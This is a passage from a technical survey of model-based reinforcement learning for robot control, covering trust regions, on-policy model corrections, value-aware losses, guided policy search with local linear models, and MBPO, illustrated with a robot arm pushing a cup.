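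Some of the gap comes from using averages in place of quantities that are hard to control. Schulman and colleagues' theory limits the largest KL divergence in any state, but their algorithm limits the average. They compared the two limits only on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, because the stricter one was too hard to compute on the other tasks. With the stricter limit, the algorithm learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. This is weak evidence for relying on the average with robots that are harder to control.

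The gain from a small certified step is also too small to verify in practice. The arm's return is 67 in six tries out of ten and 0 in the rest, a standard deviation of about 33, so measuring the return precisely enough to see a gain of 0.0028 would take over a hundred million tries. We would have to trust the guarantee, even though it depends on bounds for e and ε that the arm can't measure either.

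A large step is much easier to check. If the fast swing raises the return from 40 to 57, about 20 tries are typically enough to put the measured average two standard errors above 40. An engineer who can run 20 tries and tolerate some failures therefore learns more from running the new policy than from any of these bounds.

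## What must the model get right if it is used only near the current policy?

The largest error in the model's Q-values, e, is too strict a measure for a model that only has to choose between actions. Suppose the true returns are 50 for a firm squeeze and 30 for a gentle one, and the model predicts 70 and 50. Both predictions are 20 too high, but the firm squeeze is still 20 ahead, so the advantages are still +10 and −10. A second model that predicts 38 and 42 has errors of only 12, but it ranks the two squeezes in the wrong order.

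We can split the error in each state into a part that all actions share and a part that differs between them:

Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s) + d(s, a)

The advantage subtracts the policy's average Q in the same state, so c(s) cancels. In the condition that guarantees an improvement, the allowance can therefore shrink from 2e to the largest difference in d between two actions in the same state. That difference is 0 for the first model and 24 for the second. Shared errors arise easily. For example, if the model omits a reward that arrives whatever the arm does, its error is the same for every action.

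A constant error in the predicted state can matter even though a constant error in the predicted value cancels. Suppose the arm pushes a cup along a table towards a mark, and the model always predicts that the cup will stop 25 mm short of where it really stops. The model correctly predicts how much farther a harder push sends the cup. But whether farther is better depends on which side of the mark the cup stops, and the model can get that wrong. Improving the policy therefore requires knowing both where the cup stops now and how that changes with the push. The arm can measure where the cup stops now by running the current policy.

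### Correcting the model along the real trajectory

Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006), in *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this division of labour. It starts from the best policy according to a crude model and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy on the real system and record the trajectory.
2. For each time step, add a constant to the model, equal to the recorded next state minus the predicted one. The corrected model now reproduces the recorded trajectory exactly.
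3. In the corrected model, compute how the return changes with the policy's parameters, and move the policy uphill.

The constants don't affect the model's derivatives, so the crude model still supplies the direction of change. The corrections ensure that the method evaluates those derivatives at the states the real system visited.

Suppose the cup's mark is at 300 mm. A push of strength u sends the real cup to 500u − 50 mm, but the model predicts 400u. The model's best push is 0.75, which sends the real cup to 325 mm. Without a correction, the arm would keep repeating this push, because the model predicts that it lands the cup on the mark. Adding the missing 25 mm gives a corrected model of 400u + 25 and a new push of 0.6875. The cup then stops 6 mm short of the mark, and after one more correction it stops less than 2 mm beyond it. Each correction cuts the error to a quarter of its previous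 size, even though the model's slope stays 20% too low.

The model's slope can't be arbitrarily wrong. If it were below 250, less than half the true slope, each correction would overshoot by more than the previous error. The original method guards against this with a line search, which tries several step lengths on the real system and keeps the best.

The University of Washington's lecture notes *Iterative Learning Control* give a guarantee for systems without randomness. If the model's derivatives with respect to state and action are within ε of the true ones, the computed gradient is within Kε of the true gradient, where K depends on the length of the task and other properties of the problem. The computed gradient still points uphill if the true gradient is longer than Kε. The search therefore ends in a region where the return is nearly flat, although near the optimum it tends to oscillate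 in practice. The notes also show why the corrections matter, using an experiment in which a radio-controlled car had to follow a path and the threading of the carpet was enough to make it drift away from the plan. Abbeel and colleagues obtained near-optimal performance with a crude model and a few real trials.

### Corrections for a noisy environment

One recorded trajectory is a poor correction if the same action leads to different results each time. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to random environments and to models that the agent learns as it goes. Their method, on-policy corrections (OPC), picks one of many recorded rollouts, starts from its first state, and predicts each next state as

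recorded next state + f̂(s, a) − f̂(recorded s, recorded a),

where f̂ is the learned model's average prediction. If the policy repeats the recorded actions, the two model terms cancel and the rollout replays reality, noise included. If the action differs, the model predicts only the difference it makes. Suppose the recording contains the push of 0.75 that sent the cup to 325 mm, and the policy now tries 0.70. The plain model predicts 280 mm, the corrected one predicts 325 − 20 = 305 mm, and the true answer is 300.

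For a deterministic policy, Fröhlich and colleagues prove that OPC removes the model's error on the current policy's return, however bad the learned model is. With a finite number of recorded rollouts, the probability that this error exceeds any fixed size falls in inverse proportion to that number. The result is much weaker for a stochastic policy. Its new actions differ from the recorded ones, so the estimated return depends on the learned model again, and the bound on the error grows exponentially with episode length.

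On its own, the guarantee removes an error that matters little, since the current policy's return is already known from the arm's experience. The error on the new policy remains, and Fröhlich and colleagues assume that the model generalises to new actions. The practical benefit is a better search direction. In a one-dimensional linear system, they found that small errors in the plain model could give the policy gradient the wrong sign, and that OPC made this less common.

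They then compared OPC with their own variant of Janner and colleagues' algorithm, using ten-step rollouts and ten runs per task. The two performed almost alike on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. On versions of the same robots in another simulator, PyBullet, the variant learned little or nothing, while OPC found good policies with few real steps. The PyBullet robots start from more varied positions, which may explain the difference, though such complete failures can have other causes, such as badly scaled reward predictions. The experiments also departed from the theory's assumptions, because the policies were stochastic and some corrections came from older policies' data.

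OPC requires the policy to change slowly, or the recorded rollouts stop being relevant. It also requires the random noise to be similar in size in all states and for all actions, because it carries the recorded noise over to the new action unchanged.

### When the data can't show what an action does

The corrections adjust the level of the model's predictions, but the model still determines the direction in which they change as the policy changes. That direction can be completely wrong even when the model fits the current policy's data perfectly.

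Let s be the cup's distance from the mark and a the distance that the arm moves it, so that the real next distance is s + a. The current policy always moves the cup halfway to the mark, a = −s/2, so in the recordings the next distance is always s/2. A model that predicts a next distance of −a, whatever s is, makes no error on this data, because −a is also s/2. But it has the effect of the action backwards. The model predicts that the best action, a = 0, will put the cup on the mark, but it really leaves the cup where it is. Even a small change to the policy can make it worse. If the arm moves the cup by −0.4s instead of −0.5s, the model predicts that 40% of the distance will remain, but 60% does. Neither correction method helps, because every correction is zero.

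If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the data can't separate the effect of the action from that of the state. Adding random noise to the actions makes it possible to separate them. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and other disturbances move the cup with a standard deviation of 0.1. It then takes about 400 recorded steps before the estimated effect of an action is two standard errors away from zero. With ten times as much noise in the actions, about four steps are enough. But the noise also makes the policy perform worse, since most of the varied actions are worse than the usual one.

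Discrete actions lead to the same problem. A model trained almost only on firm squeezes can be completely wrong about gentle ones, so it needs enough data on both to compare them.

Ross and Bagnell's iterative method supplies such data because it draws half of each round's data from a fixed exploratory source, which can be the current policy with random noise added to its actions.

The even split matters because the bound from their proof would be 50 times larger if only 1% of the data came from the exploratory source. A model that can't fit all the data would also lose accuracy on the rare exploratory data to fit the rest slightly better. Ross and Bagnell saw this kind of failure in Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm, which used an expert's data only in the first round. On the simulated helicopter, it improved at first and then reached a plateau, which Ross and Bagnell attribute to the lack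 of exploration. Their own method also learned to fly the helicopter in circles with its nose pointing at the centre. It succeeded with all three exploratory sources, while fitting a model only to data from the source did not.

### Weighting errors by their effect on value

Even with data on every relevant action, a model with limited capacity will make some errors, and ordinary training reduces errors without regard to how much they matter for the task. Suppose the edge of a shelf is at 300 mm. In one recorded step the cup lands at 250 mm and the model predicts 240, and in another it lands at 302 mm and the model predicts 298. The squared errors are 100 and 16, so training puts more weight on reducing the first. But the first error is harmless because the cup is on the shelf either way, while the second makes the model predict that the cup stays on the shelf when it actually falls.

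Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fitting the full distribution of next states is more than the task requires. Value-aware model learning instead minimises the average, over the recorded states and actions, of

max over V of (E_P[V(s′)] − E_P̂[V(s′)])²

The maximum is taken over a class of possible value functions because nobody knows the right one in advance. A later, iterative version uses only the agent's current estimate of V. The difference inside the brackets also appears in the exact formula for the gap between J and Ĵ. If that difference is zero along a policy's path and the rewards are exact, the model predicts the policy's return correctly, even if it is wrong about things that don't affect value.

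This advantage depends on the task. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, it is likely to matter most when observations contain a lot of detail unrelated to reward, as camera images do. *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the early value-aware losses brought no gain in practice despite their theoretical appeal. It keeps the ordinary squared error but gives more weight to errors in directions in which the value changes quickly. The survey by Luo and colleagues also describes a related approach for policy-gradient methods, which trains the model so that the gradient computed in it matches the real one. This approach comes closest to what Abbeel and colleagues need from their crude model.

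Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that these losses can favor an inaccurate model over a perfect one when the model's predictions are random. Suppose that after a gentle squeeze the cup stays in the gripper half the time, with a value of 60, and slips half the time, with a value of 0. Training draws a next state from the model and compares its value with that of the recorded next state. A perfect model's outcome differs from the recorded one half the time, for an average squared error of 1,800. A model that always predicts some state with a value of 30 has an error of only 900. The extra 900 is the variance of the perfect model's own predictions. Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance from two or more draws and subtract it. The two models then have the same loss, as they should, since both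 predict the right average value.

The loss used by MuZero, a program that learned to play board and Atari games with its own model, has the same flaw. It also gives biased value estimates when used to train the value function with a stochastic model, even a perfect one. Deterministic models avoid both problems, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that they are enough to predict average values one step ahead. In some of their environments, though, stochastic models with the corrected loss performed better.

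Value-aware losses don't solve the problem of missing data, because they also average over only the data the agent has recorded. In the example with the reversed action, the faulty model predicts every recorded next state exactly, so its value-aware loss is also zero.

### Training the model against the policies that would exploit it

Dann and colleagues address the objective and the data together. They treat model learning as a game in which one player picks a policy and the other a model:

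min over models, max over policies, of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

The first player looks for the policy whose return the model gets most wrong, and the second adjusts the model to reduce that error. Solving the game directly would require the real return of every policy, so an ordinary reinforcement learning problem takes its place. A policy acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the model's error there, measured as a Wasserstein distance. Provably, no policy's predicted return can be wrong by more than γL times the highest total error any policy can collect, where L limits how much value can change per unit of distance. The error-seeking policy therefore shows where new data would help most. Nobody observes the error directly, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it.

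If the search stays near the current policy, the game need only include policies in the trust region. Suppose the model is off by 1 mm on slow movements and 10 mm on fast swings, γ is 0.99, and each millimetre is worth at most 0.1 in return. A policy that only makes fast swings accumulates up to 1,000 mm of discounted error, so the gap between its predicted and real returns could be as large as 99. If the trust region allows fast swings on at most 10% of steps, the total is at most 190 mm and the gap at most 19. The objective is still stricter than comparing policies requires, because it also penalises errors that are the same for every policy.

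Dann and colleagues tested the method on five simulated systems whose initial data contained few examples of abrupt events, such as hitting the ground or a joint limit. The method's error in those sensitive regions was 1.55 to 2.2 times smaller than that of a model fitted by maximum likelihood. On a pendulum, the average error rose by 38% while the error in the sensitive regions fell by more than half, which is the trade-off the objective is designed to make. But the method could request new data from any state and action, whereas the comparison model had only the initial data, so some of the gain must come from the extra data alone.

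In a second experiment, each method had a million real steps to build a simulator. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each simulator and ran it in the real task. Their simulators led to nearly optimal policies on all four tasks, while the comparison simulators, whose data came from a policy that sought reward, failed on three. This supports collecting data where the model is wrong, though the two methods also used different training losses. Giving too much weight to the hard cases made training less reliable. On a hopping robot, the error was 0.077 with the weights capped at 3, 0.119 with a cap of 10, and 0.140 with maximum likelihood.

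A policy that seeks out model errors could be dangerous on a physical arm because it may drive the joints into their stops to find them.

### One policy for acting, another for collecting data

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, look for model errors only in states from which the robot can still recover. They point out that a cautious policy, which avoids uncertain predictions, also avoids the states where better data would remove the uncertainty, so a model that learns only from this policy stays inaccurate there. If a delay or a bump then pushes the robot into such a state, the policy is poorly prepared to recover because it was trained with that model.

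Their method, RECON, is for imitation learning, in which the robot has demonstrations from an expert and no task reward. A network called a discriminator scores how closely the robot's behaviour resembles the expert's. RECON trains two policies in one shared model:

- The main policy maximises the discriminator's score minus ten times the disagreement of an ensemble, so it stays where the model is reliable.
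- The explorer maximises the score plus ten times the disagreement, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 for how recoverable the situation is. To compute this number, RECON runs the main policy in the model for five steps from where the explorer ended up, and checks how close the behaviour in the last three steps comes to the main policy's usual score.

In a real episode of 500 steps, the explorer acts for 150 steps, in 15 bursts of ten, and the main policy acts for the rest. After training, only the main policy remains.

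The fairest comparison is with CMIL, an earlier method that gives its deployed policy the same objective but has no explorer. Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same demonstrations and the same number of real steps. Success in a maze with a rolling ball was 41% with CMIL and 100% with the explorer, and success in closing a tap was 30% and 70%. The return of a simulated walking robot was 421 with CMIL and 594 with the explorer. Differences on the other five tasks were small. CMIL did slightly better at pressing a handle, with 75% success against 70%, and neither method learned to use a hammer. With only three training runs per task, differences of a few points are weak evidence that either method is better.

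Most of the large gains held up when Chen and colleagues disturbed the trained robots. With a delay in the controls, CMIL closed the tap 5% of the time and RECON 85%. Results were less consistent under sudden pushes, where RECON opened a drawer 93% of the time and CMIL 100%. The model's error over 15 steps of expert behaviour also fell by 7% to 38% on six tasks and hardly changed on the other two.

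When Chen and colleagues removed the recoverability factor, so that the explorer sought out any disagreement, early learning was about as good but later performance fell, most clearly for the walking robot and the rolling ball. RECON estimates recoverability inside the learned model, which is least reliable in the states the explorer seeks out. In real rollouts, however, the estimates correlated strongly with whether the main policy returned to expert-like behaviour. The correlation was much weaker for the policy trained with CMIL, which had collected less data on how to return.

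## How does guided policy search plan with a model that holds only near one trajectory?

Guided policy search does without a general model of the environment. For one particular motion, it fits a separate linear function to each time step, uses these functions for a single update, and then fits new ones. Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, developed this version for robots whose equations of motion nobody knows. They say that such models aren't accurate enough for standard model-based search. The method works because each update keeps the new motion close to the one that produced the data. Each round has five steps:

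1. Run the current controller on the robot several times from the same starting state.
2. For each time step, fit a linear model that predicts the next state from the state and the command.
3. Compare the improvement since the last round with the predicted one, and adjust the limit on the next change.
4. Train a neural network to imitate the controller.
5. Compute the controller with the highest predicted return within the limit, with a penalty for departing from the network.

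### A linear model for each time step

At time step t, the controller's average command is K_t x + k_t, where x is the state, and the arm adds normally distributed noise to it so that the data can show what a command does. The model for the same step is

next state = A_t x + B_t u + c_t + noise,

where u is the command. Linear regression on the recorded rollouts supplies A_t, B_t and c_t. A motion of 100 steps therefore has 100 small models, each valid only around the states that the arm passes through at that moment.

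Guided policy search takes its planning method from an older one, the iterative linear-quadratic regulator (iterative LQR). *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes how iterative LQR starts from one trajectory and approximates the dynamics as linear in the deviations from it. It solves this simpler problem backwards in time, then simulates the result forwards to get the next trajectory. The error of the linear approximation grows with the square of the deviation, as in the example of the arm pushing the cup with strength u.

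Iterative LQR needs known, differentiable dynamics. It also tries several step lengths to avoid bad steps, and on a real arm each trial would take a batch of rollouts. Levine and Abbeel estimate the derivatives by regression and limit the KL divergence instead of testing step lengths.

### One backward step in numbers

Suppose the cup is x centimetres from its mark and the arm has one move left. A move of u takes the cup to x + u. The reward is −x² − u² for the move, and then −3 times the squared final distance. (Such rewards have no lower limit, so the earlier bounds, which assume rewards between 0 and 1, don't apply. The motion has a fixed length, so there is no discount either.) The return from a move is

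Q(x, u) = −x² − u² − 3(x + u)² = −4(u + 0.75x)² − 1.75x²

The best move is −0.75x, and the value of the state is then −1.75x². This value is again quadratic in x, so the same calculation works for every earlier move. One backward pass gives the best controller for the whole motion, with no need to compare candidate plans.

Now suppose that the current controller moves the cup by −0.25x on average, with a variance of 0.125 cm². The backward step would replace it with a noiseless controller that moves the cup three times as far. The linear model may not hold for that controller's trajectories, so Levine and Abbeel limit the KL divergence between the two controllers' trajectory distributions, with the new controller's distribution as the first argument. Montgomery and Levine show that this divergence is the sum over time steps of the average KL divergence between the two controllers' command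 distributions, because both trajectory distributions use the same starting state and the same fitted model, whose probabilities cancel.

The limit enters the calculation as a price, η, for each unit of KL divergence. Dividing everything by η leaves a problem of the same form as before, in which the reward at each step is

r/η + log p̂(u | x)

Here p̂ is the probability density that the old controller gives to the command. Levine and Abbeel write the same thing for a cost, which they scale by 1/η before subtracting the logarithm. There is also a bonus for randomness in the new controller's commands. For normally distributed commands the logarithm is quadratic in u, so the backward pass still works. In the example, the part of the new Q that depends on the move is

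−(4/η)(u + 0.75x)² − 4(u + 0.25x)²

The first term favours the best move according to the model, and the second favours the old controller's move. The new average move is the weighted average of the two, −x(0.75 + 0.25η)/(1 + η), and the new variance is 0.125η/(1 + η). If the cup is typically 2 cm from the mark, the results are as follows.

| Price, η | Average move | Standard deviation (cm) | KL divergence | Predicted return |
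|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no limit) | −0.75x | 0 | infinite | −7.0 |
| 1 | −0.50x | 0.25 | 1.10 | −8.3 |
| 3 | −0.375x | 0.31 | 0.27 | −9.6 |
| 9 | −0.30x | 0.34 | 0.04 | −10.7 |
| Old controller | −0.25x | 0.35 | 0 | −11.5 |

If the limit is 0.25, η = 3 is close enough because it gives a divergence within 10% of the limit, which Levine and Abbeel accept. If the divergence is too high, they raise η and repeat the backward pass. Sun and colleagues use a similar search, which keeps lower and upper bounds on η and tries their geometric mean, changing η at most tenfold at a time. A few passes are usually enough, and none requires a new rollout.

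The penalty also affects earlier moves. With η = 3, the value of leaving the cup at x after the preceding move is −2.5x² plus a constant. Of this, −2.31x² is reward and −0.19x² is the penalty for departing from the old controller.

The noise shrinks in every row of the table, and it keeps shrinking with each later update as long as Q falls on both sides of the best command. The arm then varies its commands less each time, so the next regression has less variation to learn from. If Q curves upward, no finite command is best. Levine and Abbeel then raise η until the old controller's term restores the downward curvature, which is always possible because that term grows with η relative to the reward.

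### How large the limit should be

In *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015) derive a rule for resizing the limit, ε, after each round. They assume that the predicted gain is proportional to ε and the loss from model error to ε². The best new limit is then

ε′ = ε × (predicted gain) / (2 × (predicted gain − actual gain))

This rule uses the same information as the ratio test. The limit stays the same if half of the predicted gain is real, doubles if three quarters is real, and halves if none is. When the model predicted a gain of 32 for the fast swing and the true gain was 17, the rule would raise the limit by 7%. When the return fell by 7, it would cut the limit to 41% of its value. The formula fails if the actual gain reaches the predicted one, so a program also needs a cap on the limit.

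The rule's assumption that the gain is proportional to the KL divergence doesn't fit the cup example. Going from η = 9 to η = 3 multiplies the divergence by 6.3 but the predicted gain by only 2.3, because the gain from a small change grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. If the loss from model error is proportional to the divergence, the best factor is the square of the rule's factor. Both factors leave the limit unchanged when half of the predicted gain is real, so the rule adjusts the limit in the right direction but by too little. After the failed swing, the squared factor would cut the limit to about a sixth of its value.

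Levine and colleagues also adjust the number of rollouts. If the return predicted by the fitted models differs from the average recorded return by more than one standard deviation, the robot makes one more rollout in the next round. If the two are within half a standard deviation, it makes one fewer.

### Borrowing data from other time steps

Fitting each time step separately uses a lot of data. One of Levine and Abbeel's simulated robots, a flexible octopus arm, has 50 state variables, so a regression needs more than 50 rollouts to determine a unique linear model. But the dynamics are similar from one time step to the next and from one round to the next.

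Levine and Abbeel therefore pool the transitions from all time steps and several recent rounds, and fit a Gaussian mixture model to them. The model describes the data as overlapping clusters, and within each cluster the next state is a linear function of the state and the command. For a given time step, they find the clusters that best match its few new samples and use the clusters' weighted mean and covariance as a prior, which acts like extra samples in the regression. Suppose the prior counts as ten samples and gives an estimate of 0.8 cm of cup movement per centimetre of command, while five new samples give 0.5 cm. If the commands varied equally in both, the combined estimate is 0.7 cm.

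With the prior, most tasks needed 5 rollouts per round instead of 20, and walking needed 5 instead of 40.

In their published reply to the reviews of *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, Levine and Abbeel write that the mixture needs no extra data and may predict poorly on its own. For example, its clusters may misplace the boundary between touching and not touching a surface. As a prior, it only has to provide plausible linear models, and the new samples show which one applies. They were responding to a reviewer who argued that a detailed mixture is already a good global model, so the method's success would be unsurprising.

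### Why regression copes with contact

Contact is hard for a planner that differentiates the dynamics. Suppose the arm lowers the cup towards a shelf at height 0. A command to move the cup to height h leaves it at h if h is positive and at 0 otherwise. If the average command is 1 mm below the shelf, the derivative of the cup's final height with respect to the command is 0, so the planner has no basis for raising or lowering the command.

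Regression instead fits a line to the whole spread of commands. If the commands vary around an average of 1 mm below the shelf with a standard deviation of 2 mm, about 31% of the tries don't touch the shelf. For normally distributed commands, the slope of the best-fitting line equals this fraction, 0.31. If the average command is 1 mm above the shelf, the slope is 0.69, while the derivative is 1. The fitted line changes gradually as the motion approaches the contact, and its slope gives a useful direction on both sides of the contact.

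The line is wrong for both the free cup and the resting cup, but it is right on average for the commands the controller gives. This is another reason to keep the next controller close to the current one.

### Pegs, an octopus arm and a snake

Levine and Abbeel first tested the linear controllers on simulated robots, without a neural network. They compared them with three model-free methods and with PILCO, which learns one smooth global model. The model-free methods received 20 or 100 rollouts per round, and PILCO received 5.

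- Peg insertion, in two and three dimensions, requires fitting a peg into a narrow slot. The earlier methods could bring the peg to the slot but not insert it.
- The octopus arm has to reach a target with its tip. Earlier work had simplified its control to a few combined actions, whereas the new method controlled each degree of freedom directly and learned the task in about 20 rounds of 5 rollouts.
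- In swimming, a snake with three links has to move forward. The model-free methods never got it moving. PILCO learned a good gait because the dynamics are smooth, but it needed about 50 minutes of computation per round.

On the three-dimensional peg task, the method also beat a version of iterative LQR for noisy systems that used the true model. The true model had hard contacts, which give derivatives of little use for planning, whereas fitting a model to samples smoothed them. Levine and Abbeel acknowledge in their reply to reviewers that a simulator with softer contacts would make the task easier for iterative LQR. The comparison is good evidence that the method can handle contact, but it doesn't show that learned models are generally better than true ones.

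Walking was harder, and only guided policy search learned policies that walked consistently. The two-dimensional walker began from a demonstrated gait. Without the demonstration, the walker moved forward, but its gait didn't look natural.

### One network from several controllers

A linear controller suits one starting state, so Levine and Abbeel train a neural network on the recorded motions of several controllers to get a policy that works from many starting states. Copying alone isn't enough because a small mistake takes the network to states that are missing from its training data, where it makes larger mistakes. The method therefore penalizes the controllers for differing from the network, and increases the penalty as long as they differ. The controllers and the network gradually come to behave alike, even if the network can't reproduce the controllers' first solution.

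During training, only the linear controllers run on the robot. This is safer than running a half-trained network, and it lets the controllers use information that the network lacks. In one experiment, the controllers had the slot's position, while the network had only joint angles and velocities. The network learned to slide the peg along the surface until it reached the slot. This worked for the four slot positions used in training and for four new ones.

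Levine, Finn and colleagues took this further in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015). The linear controllers used the full state, including object positions, while a network with 92,000 parameters learned to control a real robot arm from camera images. The network learned to screw a cap onto a bottle and hang up a coat hanger, among other tasks, with tens of minutes of robot time. Someone had to place the objects in known positions during training, but not afterwards.

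Montgomery and Levine simplified how the two interact by measuring the KL limit from the network instead of from the previous controller. On a harder blind insertion task, their best variant inserted the peg in 11 of 12 cases after 12 rounds, compared with 9 of 12 for the method used by Levine, Finn and colleagues. Montgomery and Levine also derived a bound on the network's return, but optimising it directly made learning very slow because the bound is loose. They use it only to justify shrinking the KL limit when the network does much worse than expected.

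### Ten minutes on a real robot

Levine, Wagener and Abbeel trained the linear controllers on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. It learned to stack tight-fitting Lego blocks, push wooden rings onto a peg, attach the wheels of a toy airplane and screw caps onto bottles. Each task took 20 to 25 rollouts and about ten minutes. The robot moved for three or four of those minutes, and the rest went to computation and resetting.

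They then moved the target by up to 3 cm without giving the controller the new position. The table compares the controller's successes out of five with those of a planner that moved the part in a straight line to the expected position.

| Task and controller | 0 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm | 3 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego block, trained with a fixed target | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lego block, trained with shifts of about 2 cm | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
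| Lego block, straight line | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring, trained with a fixed target | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring, trained with shifts of about 2 cm | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ring, straight line | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The controllers tolerate errors of about 1 cm even though their models come from a single motion, probably because the noise in their commands exposes them to small deviations during training. Training with larger shifts helps somewhat, but the controllers still often fail when the ring is 2 cm off, about one ring's width.

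A reward based on squared distance to the target gives almost no incentive to correct the last few millimetres, so Levine and colleagues added a logarithmic penalty. With distances in metres, moving from 1 cm away to the exact target improves the squared term by 0.0001 and the logarithmic term by 2.4. The planner replaces this reward with a quadratic approximation around the current motion.

### Improving on the planner instead of copying it

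Dual Policy Iteration, by Sun and colleagues, also alternates between a neural network and a planner with linear models, but the network's update is different:

1. Run the network on the real system and fit a linear model for each time step to its data.
2. Compute linear controllers with the highest predicted return within a KL limit of the network.
3. Compute the advantages of actions relative to these controllers, and change the network to favour actions with high advantages, within a second limit.

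An advantage relative to the planner measures how much better it is to take an action once and then follow the planner than to follow the planner from the start. Training on these advantages can therefore make the network outperform the planner. In the example with the cup, the limit holds the planner to a move of −0.375x, and a network that imitated it perfectly would make the same move. But the task's reward is higher for moves closer to −0.75x, so the advantages move the network further in that direction, as far as the second limit allows.

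The difference is clearest when the limit on how far the planner can move from the network is zero. The planner is then identical to the network, so the network learns nothing by imitating it. Dual Policy Iteration instead becomes conservative policy iteration, which still improves the policy.

Dual Policy Iteration needed fewer real episodes than TRPO with a learned value function to balance a pole on a cart, perform two helicopter manoeuvres, and control swimming, hopping and running robots, in 20 random trials of each task. Both methods used rollouts of the current network, so the advantage came from what they computed from those rollouts. Knowing the reward function helped the planner, as did the quadratic rewards that Sun and colleagues designed, which suit a linear planner. Their theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, because its penalty exceeds any possible gain.

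They also trained one policy for several environments at once. They made ten versions of the cart and of a helicopter manoeuvre, with different masses and lengths, and used seven for training and three for testing. The algorithm fitted separate local models in each training environment and updated the shared network with the advantages from all of them. It again learned from fewer episodes than TRPO. A policy trained in a single environment overfitted and stopped improving on the test environments.

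### Where the method breaks down

The regression compares rollouts at the same time step, so it assumes that they are in similar states at that step. Montgomery and Levine describe consistent starting states as an assumption that standard reinforcement learning does not make. A robot arm that already holds both parts can move them back to the start itself, but a person has to put back a dropped cup. Levine, Finn and colleagues reduce the number of rollouts by letting similar starting states share one set of linear models, so that each starting state needs only one rollout per round.

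The dynamics must also be fairly smooth on the scale of the controller's noise. Regression can blend the dynamics on both sides of a contact only if the rollouts reach both sides. If a robot arm always stops 1 cm above a shelf and its commands vary by 2 mm, the rollouts contain no data on contact with the shelf. Levine and Abbeel expect tasks that mix continuous motion with discrete changes to need additional work.

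Long motions are also a problem. Sun and colleagues found that the planning horizon had to be relatively short, probably because errors in the linear and quadratic approximations accumulate from step to step. A KL limit on the whole trajectory doesn't prevent this, since a small error in A_t compounds with the errors of later steps even if the commands hardly change.

### Local linear models in 2025 and 2026

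Control engineers still use nearly the same loop. Borghesi, Sforni and Notarstefano (2025), in *DATA-DRIVEN PRONTO*, perturb the current trajectory in a series of experiments, fit a linear model to each time step, solve the quadratic problem and take a partial step towards the solution. A feedback controller keeps the perturbed runs close to the trajectory. They prove that if the method starts near an isolated optimum, it ends up within a distance of it that depends on the size of the perturbations. The proof requires a fixed starting state, exact measurements and smooth dynamics. Each round takes about as many experiments as the system has dimensions, which is more than guided policy search needs with its prior. *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization* (2025) combines iterative LQR with a learned Gaussian-process model to speed up a successor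 of PILCO.

In *Dexterous Contact-Rich Manipulation via the Contact Trust Region*, Suh, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual trusted region, which extends equally in opposite directions, has the wrong shape for contact. When a finger pushes a cup, a linear model may correctly predict that pushing 1 mm farther moves the cup 1 mm farther, but it also wrongly predicts that pulling the finger back 1 mm drags the cup back with it. Their region excludes such plans by requiring the predicted contact forces to be physically possible. The models come from a simulator with smoothed contacts, not from data. Using the new region, a robot hand turned a cube through 150 planned moves in a row before the hand overheated, and computing the library of moves took under ten minutes on a laptop.

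A plan that stays inside this region can still fail because of smoothing. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) reports that a planner with a contact trust region reached its goal in the smoothed model by pushing an object without touching it, and failed under the true contact dynamics. The paper's method computes how far the smoothed model can be from the true dynamics and allows for that error when planning.

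*Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (2026) uses weighted regression to fit a linear model near the target, then builds it into a Koopman model, which represents nonlinear motion as linear motion in a larger set of learned features. At the target, the resulting controller is identical to the LQR controller for the fitted linear model. The learned features can therefore improve on LQR only away from the target, where the linear model is no longer accurate.

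## Can short model rollouts replace a limit on the policy?

Guided policy search keeps each new controller near the previous motion. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which Janner and colleagues tested in 2019, does not limit the policy this way. Instead, it keeps the model rollouts short so that errors have little time to compound.

### Many short rollouts from real states

ME-TRPO and SLBO start their model rollouts where the task starts, so a rollout has to be long to reach the later stages. MBPO starts each rollout from a random state among all the real states it has recorded and simulates k steps with the latest policy. The arm can then practise putting the cup down without first simulating the reach and the grasp, because the recordings already contain states with the cup above the shelf. Janner and colleagues call this a branched rollout, and Sutton's Dyna is the special case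 k = 1.

The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the real data. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state and the reward.
2. Take one real action with the current policy and record the result.
3. Simulate 400 rollouts of k steps, picking one of the networks at random for each step.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated data, then go back to step 2. Retrain the networks at regular intervals.

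The updates come from soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method. SAC trains a network called the critic to estimate Q, and shifts the policy towards actions with high Q while keeping some randomness. The KL divergence that SAC minimises is between the policy and a distribution that favours high Q, so it does not keep the new policy close to the old one.

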